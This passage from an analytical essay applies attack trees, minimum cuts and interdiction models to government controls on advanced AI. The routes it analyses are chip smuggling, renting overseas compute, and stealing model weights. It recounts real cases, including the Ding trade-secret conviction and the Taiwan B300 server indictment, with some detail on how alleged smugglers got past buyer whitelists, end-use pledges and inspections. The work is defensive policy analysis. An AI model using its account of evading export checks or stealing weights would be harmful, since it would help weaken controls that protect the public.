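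The thief can also pass the weights on. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 0.036 chance of stealing the same model, and any group that succeeded would publish it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 0.31. If one did, the company could download the model without attempting a theft itself. Ten groups of chip smugglers would help the company less, because each would charge for every chip and they might all be trying to get the same stock.

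A company that wants to offer a stolen model to millions of customers still needs many chips to run it, and the adding-up rule applies again to that part of its plan.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists found similar rules in studying public goods, goods shared by a whole community, such as flood defences. They had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other possibilities. With a "weakest-link" good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets. He pictured a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of dike, and the lowest stretch sets the level of protection for the whole island. With a "best-shot" good, the largest contribution determines what everybody gets, as when a community needs a single great success that anyone might achieve.

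In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount available to the community.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied these ideas to the reliability and security of computer systems, using city walls as an illustration. A city's safety may depend on the total effort its builders put into a wall, on the wall's height at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

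If an adversary picks the easiest route, the controls on separate routes are a weakest-link good for the defenders, because the worst-guarded route determines how safe they all are. For the adversary, the same routes are a best-shot good. Getting chips from several sources corresponds to total effort, where the adversary's suppliers make the contributions. A company that tries every route fits none of the three cases exactly, because its overall chance of success (0.795) is between the highest chance for any single route (0.72) and the sum of the chances for all routes (0.996).

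The picture of several walls doesn't fit layered controls on a single route, because it gives a lower wall no value at all.

Varian was mainly interested in how much effort each defender will make when they all benefit but each pays its own costs. In the weakest-link case, a defender gains nothing by doing more than the least willing of the others, so the defender with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the security of the whole system. Adding defenders makes the system less secure if their costs differ, because one of them is more likely to find security very expensive.

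The businesses that guard the routes to advanced AI have very different incentives. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its own weights, while a data centre in Southeast Asia may earn much of its income from the customers it is supposed to turn away. If a company seeking advanced AI can get what it wants from either, the developer's extra effort achieves little as long as the data centre accepts that company as a customer.

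In Varian's analysis of liability, when efforts simply add up, the law can make the party with the cheapest precautions pay for everybody's losses. The other parties then have no reason to take precautions because they will be compensated, but this does no harm, since the first party should be taking all the precautions anyway. In the weakest-link case, every party has to make an effort, so Varian prefers a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care for everyone and a party that falls below it pays the others if the system fails. For AI controls, this is an argument for a common minimum standard across the routes, at least where any one of them would give the adversary everything it needs.

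### Displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when a control makes one route harder and the adversary moves to another. Suppose the government gradually tightens the rules on renting, and the company always picks the route most likely to succeed. Cutting renting's chance of success from 0.72 to 0.24 lowers the company's overall chance by 48 percentage points. Cutting it from 0.24 to zero achieves nothing more, because the company can smuggle instead, with the same 0.24 chance of success. Hardening only the preferred route can lower the adversary's chance of success by no more than the gap between that route and the next best one.

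This gap may be very small. If smuggling had a 0.70 chance of success, even a perfect ban on renting would lower the company's chance by only 2 percentage points.

The same limit applies to expected profit. The company that values a model at $100 million expects to make $42.0 million by renting or $16.1 million by smuggling. Even the strictest controls on renting can reduce its expected profit by at most the difference, $25.9 million, because it can switch to smuggling. To reduce the profit further, the defender also has to make smuggling harder.

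But this argument depends on the company being able to switch immediately and for free. If it needs to spend $10 million on contacts, paperwork and a front company before its first attempt at smuggling, its profit from switching falls to $6.1 million, and the most that controls on renting can cost it rises to $35.9 million. In general, the cost of switching adds to the gap in profit between the two routes. If switching costs more than $16.1 million, smuggling is no longer profitable, and a company with no other profitable route will give up.

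Switching routes in practice does involve this sort of expense. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a Chinese company that trained a model on rented servers in Malaysia. After several months of preparation, four employees flew in with 60 hard drives of training data. The company had signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the Malaysian side now wanted it to register locally.

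When the adversary needs a certain quantity, displacement also depends on how much more the remaining routes can supply. In the 100-unit example, a company that can no longer rent would have to increase its smuggling from 40 units to 70, which may require more suppliers and shipments and create more chances of getting caught.

Early evidence from the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres suggests that the real alternatives have limits of this kind. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times (*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*) that Chinese companies were looking for ways into American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. They considered this risky and expected large enough clusters of chips to be hard to find. They also said the smuggled hardware in China fell far short of what training requires. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's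 largest producer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

Some companies seem to have lost time or capacity as a result. Korea JoongAng Daily relays reports that Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the restrictions could delay Zhipu AI's next model from November into 2027. The companies had hardly had time to find replacements when these reports came out, so the reports are better evidence that switching is slow than that it will fail.

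An adversary can shorten the delay a control causes if it expects the control. The US rule on China's remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A week earlier, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Chinese companies expected tighter restrictions and were already trying to reserve capacity abroad.

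Switching to another route also tends to get easier once somebody has done it. A company that has found a reliable smuggler can use the same one next year, and engineers who have learned to train models on unfamiliar chips don't have to learn it again. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. If that works, other Chinese developers may find the domestic route easier than it looks now, although they will still have to compete for Huawei's limited output.

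## Calculating with steps and routes together

Most real routes mix AND and OR nodes. A smuggler needs both chips and a way to move them, but may have several places to buy the chips. To get one figure for the whole tree, the analyst starts with the steps at the bottom and works upwards, applying the AND rules at AND nodes and the OR rules at OR nodes.

### Working from the bottom up

The tree below gives the company two ways to get chips for smuggling, and splits renting and theft into two steps each:

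- The company has an advanced model to use (OR)
  - It trains a model on smuggled chips (AND)
    - It gets hold of chips (OR)
      - A: It buys them through a front company
      - B: It buys them from a second-hand dealer
    - C: It gets them to its laboratory and keeps them running
  - It trains a model on rented chips (AND)
    - D: It passes a data centre's customer check
    - E: It pays the rent and moves its training data there
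  - It steals a finished model (AND)
    - F: It breaks into a developer's network
    - G: It copies out the weights

The analyst first labels the leaves, which are the steps with nothing beneath them. The labels are invented but match the totals used earlier for the three routes.

| Step | Cost in $ million | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A: front company | 11 | 0.5 |
| B: second-hand dealer | 14 | 0.4 |
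| C: transport and running | 4 | 0.48 |
| D: customer check | 2 | 0.8 |
| E: rent and data | 28 | 0.9 |
| F: break-in | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| G: copying | 0.4 | 0.12 |

For the cheapest attack, each OR node takes the lowest cost beneath it and each AND node takes the sum. In millions of dollars, obtaining chips costs the lower of 11 and 14, which is 11. Smuggling then costs 11 + 4 = 15, renting costs 2 + 28 = 30 and theft costs 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The top node takes the lowest of these, so the cheapest attack is theft, at $1 million.

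For the most likely attack, each OR node takes the highest of its children's chances and each AND node takes their product. Smuggling comes to 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24, renting to 0.72 and theft to 0.036, so the top node gets 0.72.

The analyst finds the route behind the answer by noting at each OR node which branch supplied the value, then following these notes down from the top. The cheapest attack is F and G, and the one most likely to succeed is D and E. The cheapest attack fails 96 times in 100, so a defender who looked only at its $1 million cost would misjudge the danger.

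The analyst can instead keep every attack that no other attack beats on both cost and chance. Theft, renting and smuggling through a front company all stay on that list. Smuggling with chips from the dealer drops off, because at $18 million and a 0.192 chance it is both dearer and less likely to work than using the front company. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, show that the bottom-up method can carry such lists up the tree as well as single numbers. They also give the pairs of rules for several other questions:

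| What the analyst wants to know | Rule at an OR node | Rule at an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest attack | Lowest | Sum |
| Fastest attack, one step at a time | Lowest | Sum |
| Fastest attack, all steps at once | Lowest | Highest |
| Least skill needed | Lowest | Highest |
| Likeliest attack | Highest | Product |
| Most damaging attack | Highest | Sum |

The calculation visits each node once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

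### When the answer can be trusted

Any pair of rules will produce a number at the top, but that number may depend on how the analyst drew the tree. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) worked out the conditions under which it can't. They treat a tree as shorthand for a list of attacks, each a collection of steps. The company's tree stands for four attacks: A with C, B with C, D with E, and F with G. Another analyst might describe the same attacks by putting all four directly under the top node.

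The two drawings are certain to give the same value if the rules meet two conditions. The order and grouping of the values must make no difference to either rule, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition in school algebra. The rules for the cheapest attack pass this test. For smuggling,

4 + min(11, 14) = min(4 + 11, 4 + 14) = 15

so it doesn't matter whether the analyst picks the cheaper supplier first or works out the cost of each complete attack first. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), most research on attack-tree analysis still follows Mauw and Oostdijk's approach.

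The rules for a company that tries everything fail the test because they can produce different answers for two drawings of the same situation. The difference comes from shared steps.

### How shared steps break the calculation

Suppose the front company has a 0.5 chance of getting past the supplier's checks. If it does, it tries to smuggle some of the chips into China and rent out the rest from Malaysia, and each plan has a 0.8 chance of working.

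An analyst who draws these as two complete routes gives each a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of working. Treating the routes as independent, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one works as 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

The right answer is 0.48. Out of 100 attempts, 50 fail at the supplier, which blocks both routes. In the other 50, both routes fail 4% of the time, so 48 succeed. The 0.64 figure includes cases where the company gets past the supplier on one route but fails at the supplier on the other, which can't happen with a single purchase. It would be correct if each route needed its own purchase and the two purchases were independent.

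Here the double counting makes the adversary look stronger than it is. When a shared step helps with two things the adversary needs, double counting makes the adversary look weaker than it is. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door to enter an office. The intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard ($30) or with a forged badge ($100), and the door by following an employee ($80) or with a forged badge ($100).

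The bottom-up calculation adds $30 for the turnstile and $80 for the door to get $110. But one forged badge opens both, so the intruder can get in for $100. The calculation also gives the wrong route, so a manager who relied on it might train the guard and lecture the staff about holding doors open, but leave the badges as easy to forge as before.

The method fails here because it keeps only one number for each node. The analyst can't tell from $30 and $80 alone that achieving both sub-goals costs $100. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg solve this by keeping four numbers: $0 for achieving neither, $80 for the door, $30 for the turnstile and $100 for both. This works, but the count doubles with each additional sub-goal that the analyst has to track jointly.

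Whether a step is really shared depends on the facts. If the guard keeps the badge at the turnstile, the intruder needs a second one for the door, and $110 is correct. A front company may serve for several purchases, but passing a customer check at one data centre probably won't satisfy the next. Mauw and Oostdijk count a step once for every use. They mention that an analyst who wants to count it only once must also require that combining a value with itself at an AND node leaves it unchanged.

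Costs fail this condition, since paying $100 twice comes to $200. Skill meets it, because a burglar needs no more skill to pick the same lock twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the ordinary bottom-up method remains correct despite shared steps if both rules meet this condition and adding a step never improves an attack. Their result covers the least skill needed and the fastest attack when all steps can run at once, but not costs or probabilities, which most people want from the tree.

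### Two repairs and what they cost

One fix is to list the minimal attack sets and calculate from them. PTC's *MOCUS*, a software company's manual page, describes a standard way to make the list. The analyst starts at the top and replaces each node with the branches beneath it. An AND node adds all its branches to the current set, while an OR node produces a separate set for each branch.

For the office, this gives four lists: distract and follow, distract and forge, forge and follow, and forge twice. If the intruder can reuse the badge, forging twice is the same as forging once. The analyst strikes out any list that contains another, which removes the two that combine forging with something else. Two minimal attack sets remain, forging alone at $100 and distracting plus following at $110, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

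Probabilities need one more correction because two attack sets can both succeed. In the front-company example, each set has a 0.4 chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance of at least one success is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.48. The formula has seven terms for three sets and 1,023 for ten.

The list can also get very long. If an adversary has to pass ten checks and has two separate ways past each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal attack sets. With twenty checks, there are more than a million.

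The other repair is a binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the steps. Every path through it ends in success or failure, and no path includes the same question twice, so a shared step can't count twice. For the front company it looks like this:

- Does the purchase succeed? If not, the attack fails.
- If it does, does shipping to China work? If so, the attack succeeds.
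- If shipping fails, does the Malaysian plan work? If so, the attack succeeds, and otherwise it fails.

The analyst again works backwards, starting at the last question, where the chance of success is 0.8. The chance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at the shipping question and 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 at the purchase.

Fault-tree analysts introduced this method to calculate failure probabilities. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extended it to a broad class of attack-tree calculations, including finding the cheapest attack. To calculate costs, the analyst compares, at each question, the cheapest way to succeed without the step and the cheapest way with it, including the step's own cost. In the office example, the first question is whether the intruder forges a badge. If so, the attack is complete and costs $100. If not, the intruder has to distract the guard and follow an employee, which costs $110.

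The calculation takes time in proportion to the size of the diagram, but in the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the number of steps. Its size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice the diagrams are often small. If part of the tree shares no steps with the rest, the analyst can also save work by solving that part separately and replacing it with its answer. The paper leaves open how to calculate efficiently for trees that have both shared steps and steps in a fixed order.

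Calculating the result for a tree of AI controls with a few dozen steps is unlikely to take much computing power. It is harder to notice that two entries, perhaps written by different people in different words, refer to the same front company.

### Attack sets and blocking sets on one tree

The four attacks in the company's tree (AC, BC, DE and FG) are its minimal attack sets. A blocking set must include at least one step from each. To close smuggling, the government can deny C, or both A and B. To close renting it can deny D or E, and to close theft it can deny F or G. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal blocking sets, such as {C, D, G} and {A, B, D, G}. The second has four steps, but it is minimal because dropping any one of them would reopen a route.

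The word "path" causes the same confusion as "cut", but in reverse. PTC's *Qualitative Analysis* defines a path set as a set of events that guarantee, by not occurring, that the top event doesn't occur either. So the two fields use the same pair of words the opposite way round:

| | Enough for the attacker | Enough for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tree analysis | Cut set (AC) | Path set (C, D, G) |
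| Graph theory | Path (AC) | Cut (C, D, G) |

Blocking sets can differ greatly in price. Suppose the government would have to spend these amounts, again invented, to make each step impossible:

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of denial in $ million | 20 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 12 |

The bottom-up method can find the cheapest blocking set if the analyst swaps the rules, adding at OR nodes and taking the lowest value at AND nodes. Denying both sources of chips costs $45 million ($20 million + $25 million), but denying C costs only $18 million, so closing the smuggling route costs $18 million. Closing the renting route costs $10 million and closing the theft route costs $12 million, for a total of $40 million.

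Mauw and Oostdijk give this pair of rules as an example of one that fails their conditions. If the analyst instead adds up the cheapest defence against each attack on the list, the total is 18 + 18 + 10 + 12 = $58 million, which counts the cost of C twice. The correct answer is $40 million, which the tree gives because each step appears in it only once. If a step appeared in two places, the tree's answer would be wrong too.

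A graph avoids that problem because a shared step needs to appear only once. The minimum cut is the cheapest set of lines whose removal separates the start from the goal. For the company, it is again C, D and G, at $40 million. A standard theorem of graph theory provides a check. If each line were a pipe with a capacity equal to its cost of denial, the maximum flow from start to goal would equal the cost of the minimum cut. Here 18 units can flow through smuggling, 10 through renting and 12 through theft, for a total of 40.

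Computers find minimum cuts quickly even in large networks, but the method assumes that removing each line takes separate effort. If one customs rule would remove twenty lines at once, a plain minimum cut counts the effort of that rule twenty times, and the analyst needs a more complicated model.

### Raising the cost of the cheapest route

A government with only $30 million can't close all three routes. Few controls make a step impossible, and most make it slower or more expensive. The defender's problem is then to use a limited budget to make the adversary's best remaining route as slow or expensive as possible.

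*Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) analyses this problem for an adversary who takes the shortest path through a network, where length can stand for distance, time or money. The defender moves first and lengthens some of the lines. The adversary sees the result and takes whichever path is now shortest. One way to solve the problem is to find the defender's best plan against a list of the adversary's known paths, work out which path the adversary would take in response, add that path to the list and plan again. Israeli and Wood developed methods of this sort that were far faster than solving the whole problem directly.

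A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose three routes share no steps and take the adversary 4, 10 and 12 units of effort. The defender has nine units of hardening, each of which adds one unit of effort to one route.

| How the defender uses nine units | Costs afterwards | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| All nine on the cheapest route | 13, 10, 12 | 10 |
| Three on each route | 7, 13, 15 | 7 |
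| Seven and a half on the first, one and a half on the second | 11.5, 11.5, 12 | 11.5 |

An even split does worst, because six of the nine units go to routes the adversary wasn't going to use. Putting all nine units on the lowest-cost route works until its cost reaches 10. After that, the adversary switches to the second route, so the last three units have no effect.

The best plan uses six units to raise the first route to 10, then splits the remaining three equally between the first two routes, which brings both to 11.5. The third route stays as it is. Raising the first two any higher would take more than the nine units available. Reaching 12, for example, would take 8 + 2 = 10. If hardening comes only in whole units, the best result is 11.

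When the defender wants to cause delay, routes are compared by how long they take, and the best step to delay may not be obvious. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a country that wants its first few nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and an opponent who delays some of the roughly 200 tasks involved. The country then picks whichever of three uranium-enrichment technologies lets it finish soonest, and uses extra resources to speed up some tasks.

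The longest chain of dependent tasks sets a project's finishing date, and Brown and colleagues report that military planners usually want to attack tasks on that chain. In a small example, delaying any one of those tasks sets the project back by two weeks. Another task off the chain has two weeks to spare, but the attacker can delay it by six, so attacking it sets the project back by four weeks.

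The model favours the opponent by assuming that the opponent learns which technology the country has chosen before having to act against tasks specific to that technology. A government defending against an AI company may not have this advantage, since the company can switch routes after the government publishes its rule.

### One control for every route

In the study's example, all three technologies include "cascade loading" (roughly, filling the enrichment equipment with uranium gas). Brown and colleagues found that this task was a weak point for the country however much effort the opponent could make. The costs in the example are fictitious, but a step that every route includes is generally a good target because the adversary can't avoid a control on it by changing routes.

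If the three routes in the allocation example share one step and the defender puts all nine units there, the costs rise from 4, 10 and 12 to 13, 19 and 21. The cheapest route now costs 13, compared with 11.5 under the best plan for separate routes. The defender also doesn't need to know which route is cheapest, and that may be worth more than the extra 1.5 units.

The danger is that one failure removes the protection from every route at the same time. Go back to the front company with its two plans, each of which works 0.8 of the time after the purchase. With a single supplier check that it passes half the time, its chance of success is 0.48. If each plan instead needed its own purchase and had its own independent check of the same quality, the chance would be 0.64. Now suppose that a check stops working altogether, perhaps because somebody has bribed the inspector:

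| | All checks working | One check fails | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared check | 0.48 | 0.96 | – |
| A separate check on each route | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The shared check gives better protection while it works and worse protection after a failure. If each check has a 10% chance of failing in this way, the company's overall chance is about 0.53 with the shared check and 0.69 with the separate ones, so the shared check is still better on average. But it has a 10% chance of leaving the defender with no working check, compared with 1% for two separate checks that fail independently. A defender who could not tolerate that risk might still keep some controls further along each route.

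The defender also has to be sure that every route includes the shared step. The second-hand dealer, for example, lets a buyer avoid the supplier's checks. Smuggling and renting both include getting computing power for training, but a company that steals a finished model doesn't need to train one.

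## What each goal requires, and where people and data fit

The goal at the top of the company's tree, "the company has an advanced model to use", is vague. The company might only want its engineers to query a leading American model over the internet. It might want its own copy, which no provider could switch off. It might want to train models as good as the leading ones, or to offer a model to millions of customers. These goals have different requirements, so controls that block every route to one may leave another open.

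### Four goals and four trees

The least demanding goal is to use a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, through somebody else's service:

- The company uses a frontier model through a service (AND)
  - It gets an account (OR)
    - It signs up in its own name, if the provider allows that
    - It signs up through a front company or a reseller
  - It keeps the account for as long as it needs it
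  - The model does the work that the company wants, despite the provider's safeguards

The provider supplies the chips, the electricity and the engineers, so a check on chip sales does not belong in this tree. But the provider can watch what the company does and close the account at any time.

A company that wants independence needs the weights:

- The company holds the weights of a frontier model (OR)
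  - A developer publishes them and the company downloads them
  - It steals them (AND)
    - It gets into a developer's systems, from outside or with an employee's help
    - It copies the files out before anybody stops it
  - It trains a comparable model itself

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI.

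The last branch of that tree is a goal in its own right, and a much harder one:

- The company trains a comparable model (AND)
  - It gets enough computing power (OR)
    - It buys or smuggles chips from abroad
    - It rents chips
    - It uses chips made in its own country
  - It gets the training data
  - It has the know-how
  - It has the electricity
  - It has the money

The company needs all five inputs, but it may not have to obtain them separately. Money pays for most of the others. A company that rents chips gets electricity in the same contract, and usually software and staff to keep the chips running, just as one forged badge gets the intruder through both the turnstile and the door. An analyst who adds up separate prices for the five inputs will therefore overstate the cost of renting. A company that smuggles chips also has to find a building, a power supply and engineers who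 can make thousands of chips work together.

The fourth goal takes in the second:

- The company runs a frontier model for millions of users (AND)
  - It holds the weights
  - It has enough computing power to answer everybody
  - It has the electricity
  - It has engineers who can keep a large service going
  - It has the money to pay for all this until the customers do

| Goal | Weights | Chips | Training data | Know-how |
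|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model through a service | No | No | No | Very little |
| Hold the weights | Yes | Only if it trains the model itself | Only if it trains the model itself | Depends on the route |
| Train a comparable model | Produces them | A great many | Yes | The most |
| Run a model for millions | Yes | More with every user | Only if it trains the model itself | Enough to run a large service |

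A defender should therefore decide which goal is most worrying before drawing an attack graph. If the fear is that a small group will use a dangerous model once, the second goal matters most, along with a few chips to run the model on. The fourth goal matters most if the fear is that a foreign company will take the world market. Chip controls affect the fourth goal far more than the second.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

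The theft branch of the company's earlier tree left out the hardware needed to run the stolen model, but this omission hardly matters for a modest deployment. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip), but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few. If "a few" means eight, training takes 1,250 to 12,500 times as many chips as running the model.

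The gap is so wide because training requires the chips to process an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights repeatedly, and the developer wants this finished in months. To answer one user's question, the chips only have to apply the finished weights to it. The main requirement is that the weights fit on the chips. If each chip had 150 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model would need seven chips to hold it, and in practice somewhat more to leave working space.

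"A few" may be too low for two reasons. Barnett's figures are based on works from 2023 and 2025, and unpublished models may be larger than published ones. Developers have also found that a model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer on each one, as current "reasoning" models do. A thief with eight chips could run such a model but might wait a long time for its best answers or settle for worse ones.

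Serving the public is different because the number of chips needed grows with the number of users. Suppose a cluster of eight chips can answer 200 people at the same time. If a service has two million users and 5% of them are using it at any moment, it has to answer 100,000 people at once, which takes 500 clusters, or 4,000 chips. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on the model and what users ask for.

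We can now compare a company that has copied a model with one that has to train its own, using 10,000 chips, the lower of Barnett's two figures:

| Chips the company can get | A model for its own staff | A service for two million users |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only with copied weights | Out of reach |
| 5,000 | Only with copied weights | Only with copied weights |
| 12,000 | With copied weights or its own | With copied weights or its own |

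The company that trains its own model doesn't need 14,000 chips, because it can use the same chips for training and then for serving users. It would need all 14,000 if it wanted to train its next model while serving users with the current one.

So theft and buying chips are only partly alternatives. Stealing a model replaces the chips the company would have used for training, but the company still needs chips to serve its customers. If a new rule cuts its supply from 12,000 chips to 5,000, the company can no longer train a frontier model, but it can still run the whole service with a stolen one. If the rule cuts the supply to 3,000, the company can still serve 1.5 million users. In this example, training requires a minimum number of chips, while the number of users the company can serve falls in proportion to its supply.

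The probability of success also depends on the goal. Theft had a 0.036 chance of success. If the company then has a 0.95 chance of finding eight chips, its chance of stealing a model and being able to use it is about 0.034. If it has only a 0.5 chance of finding 4,000 chips, its chance of building a mass service on theft is 0.018. Those 4,000 chips would have to come from the smugglers and landlords who supply the other routes, so getting computing power becomes a step that the routes share.

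Because of this difference, Barnett would have governments restrict training before a dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained one, authorities would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, which he considers substantially harder. Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, since a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

### Know-how as an input

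Know-how sits under the AND node for training, and the company can get it by hiring people who have it, reading published research, working things out by trial and error, or taking another company's documents.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. It described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card for fast connections, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case covered hardware and software for training and running models, but did not include a finished model.

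Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China called Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which refers to Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Saying "just" ignores most of the requirements in the AND node. Even with all the files, Zhisuan would have needed the ten thousand cards, a building with enough electricity, training data, and the money that Ding was asking investors for. This kind of know-how is also more useful on some routes than on others. A company that runs its own smuggled or domestic chips has to solve the problems that Google's software solves, while a company that rents from a competent data centre can leave many of them to the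 operator.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

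In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Neither sanctions nor a prison sentence can recover a copied file, but sanctions may make it harder for a company to raise money or buy equipment. An AND node requires every input, so withholding money or equipment can be enough to block the goal even after the file has been copied.

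US export law also controls the sharing of know-how inside the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, known as a deemed export, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*, and Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021.

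As researchers find better methods, their know-how also reduces the computing power the company needs to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 a year from now at the low end, and fewer than 170 at the high end. The range is too wide to help a defender much in planning, but even the low estimate means that a fixed limit on chips becomes less restrictive every year.

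This helps the company if "comparable" in the third tree means as good as today's best model, because the company can wait for the price to fall. It may not help if the company wants to match the leaders at the time it finishes, since they can also use the better methods to improve their models.

Experts may be easier to monitor than documents. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can currently advance the frontier in a meaningful way, so a government might struggle to gather them for a secret project unnoticed. He adds that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

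### Insiders on several routes

Ding was an insider on the know-how route. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought a case involving insiders on the chip route, charging nine people over the export of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that one is an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors identify only by the surname Chang and describe as the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. Two others worked for Super Micro, which makes the servers. Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China and an attempt to send another 56 failed.

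The sale had to pass a series of checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays an account of the indictment by the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes, describes them along with the ways in which the defendants allegedly got past them:

- **Approved buyers.** Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold these servers only to companies on a whitelist. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got onto it and ordered 130 servers.
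- **End use.** Buyers had to sign a promise not to pass the servers on to forbidden customers. Flying Tiger declared that it would use them itself, in Taiwan.
- **Payment.** A distributor listed on the stock exchange placed the order, which reportedly kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's money came from.
- **Inspection.** A large order required a visit to the site. Flying Tiger presented a quotation for data-centre space in place of a lease, and the inspectors visited a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 such servers. Nobody objected.

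Chang allegedly emailed Nvidia's headquarters that the inspection was complete. One Super Micro manager allegedly coached the buyer through the review, and another allegedly found out where the servers were going and accepted a share of the commissions.

These are allegations. Chang is charged with forgery and breach of trust in a district court. Nvidia disputes the charges and, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, says its own investigation found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged diversion.

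If the prosecutors are right, this is another case of checks that fail together, because the sellers' own employees could help the buyer pass several of them. Taiwan's Coast Guard, which neither company controls, seized the last 56 servers in May. A check by an outside body can fail too, but the same insiders are less able to make it fail.

The case also has a step shared by all three shipping routes, which began with the same approved order. Of the 74 servers, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and 8 went to Japan and then Hong Kong. Closing the Indonesian route would have left the other two open, but refusing the order would have closed all three.

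It is tempting to conclude that "insider" should be one node in the graph with lines to every route. But different routes need different insiders:

- To get chips, the company needs somebody who can approve a sale or an inspection.
- To rent computing power, it needs somebody at a data centre who can wave a customer through.
- To get weights, it needs somebody with access to the files, or to the systems that protect them.
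- To get know-how, it needs an engineer who will bring documents, or who will simply change jobs and bring experience.

A sales manager at Nvidia can't copy a developer's weights, and an engineer at Google can't release Super Micro's servers. Drawing a single insider node makes it look as if one good vetting programme protects every route, when each employer has to run its own. Drawing a separate insider for each route can also be a mistake, because a cloud company may both rent out chips and store a developer's weights, and one of its administrators might then be a step on two routes. The graph should have a node for each position that somebody could abuse, with lines only to the routes that position opens.

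### Data from many sources

Training data is as necessary as chips, but most laws that affect it have purposes other than keeping an excluded actor from training a model. Copyright law protects authors, and privacy law protects the people the data describes.

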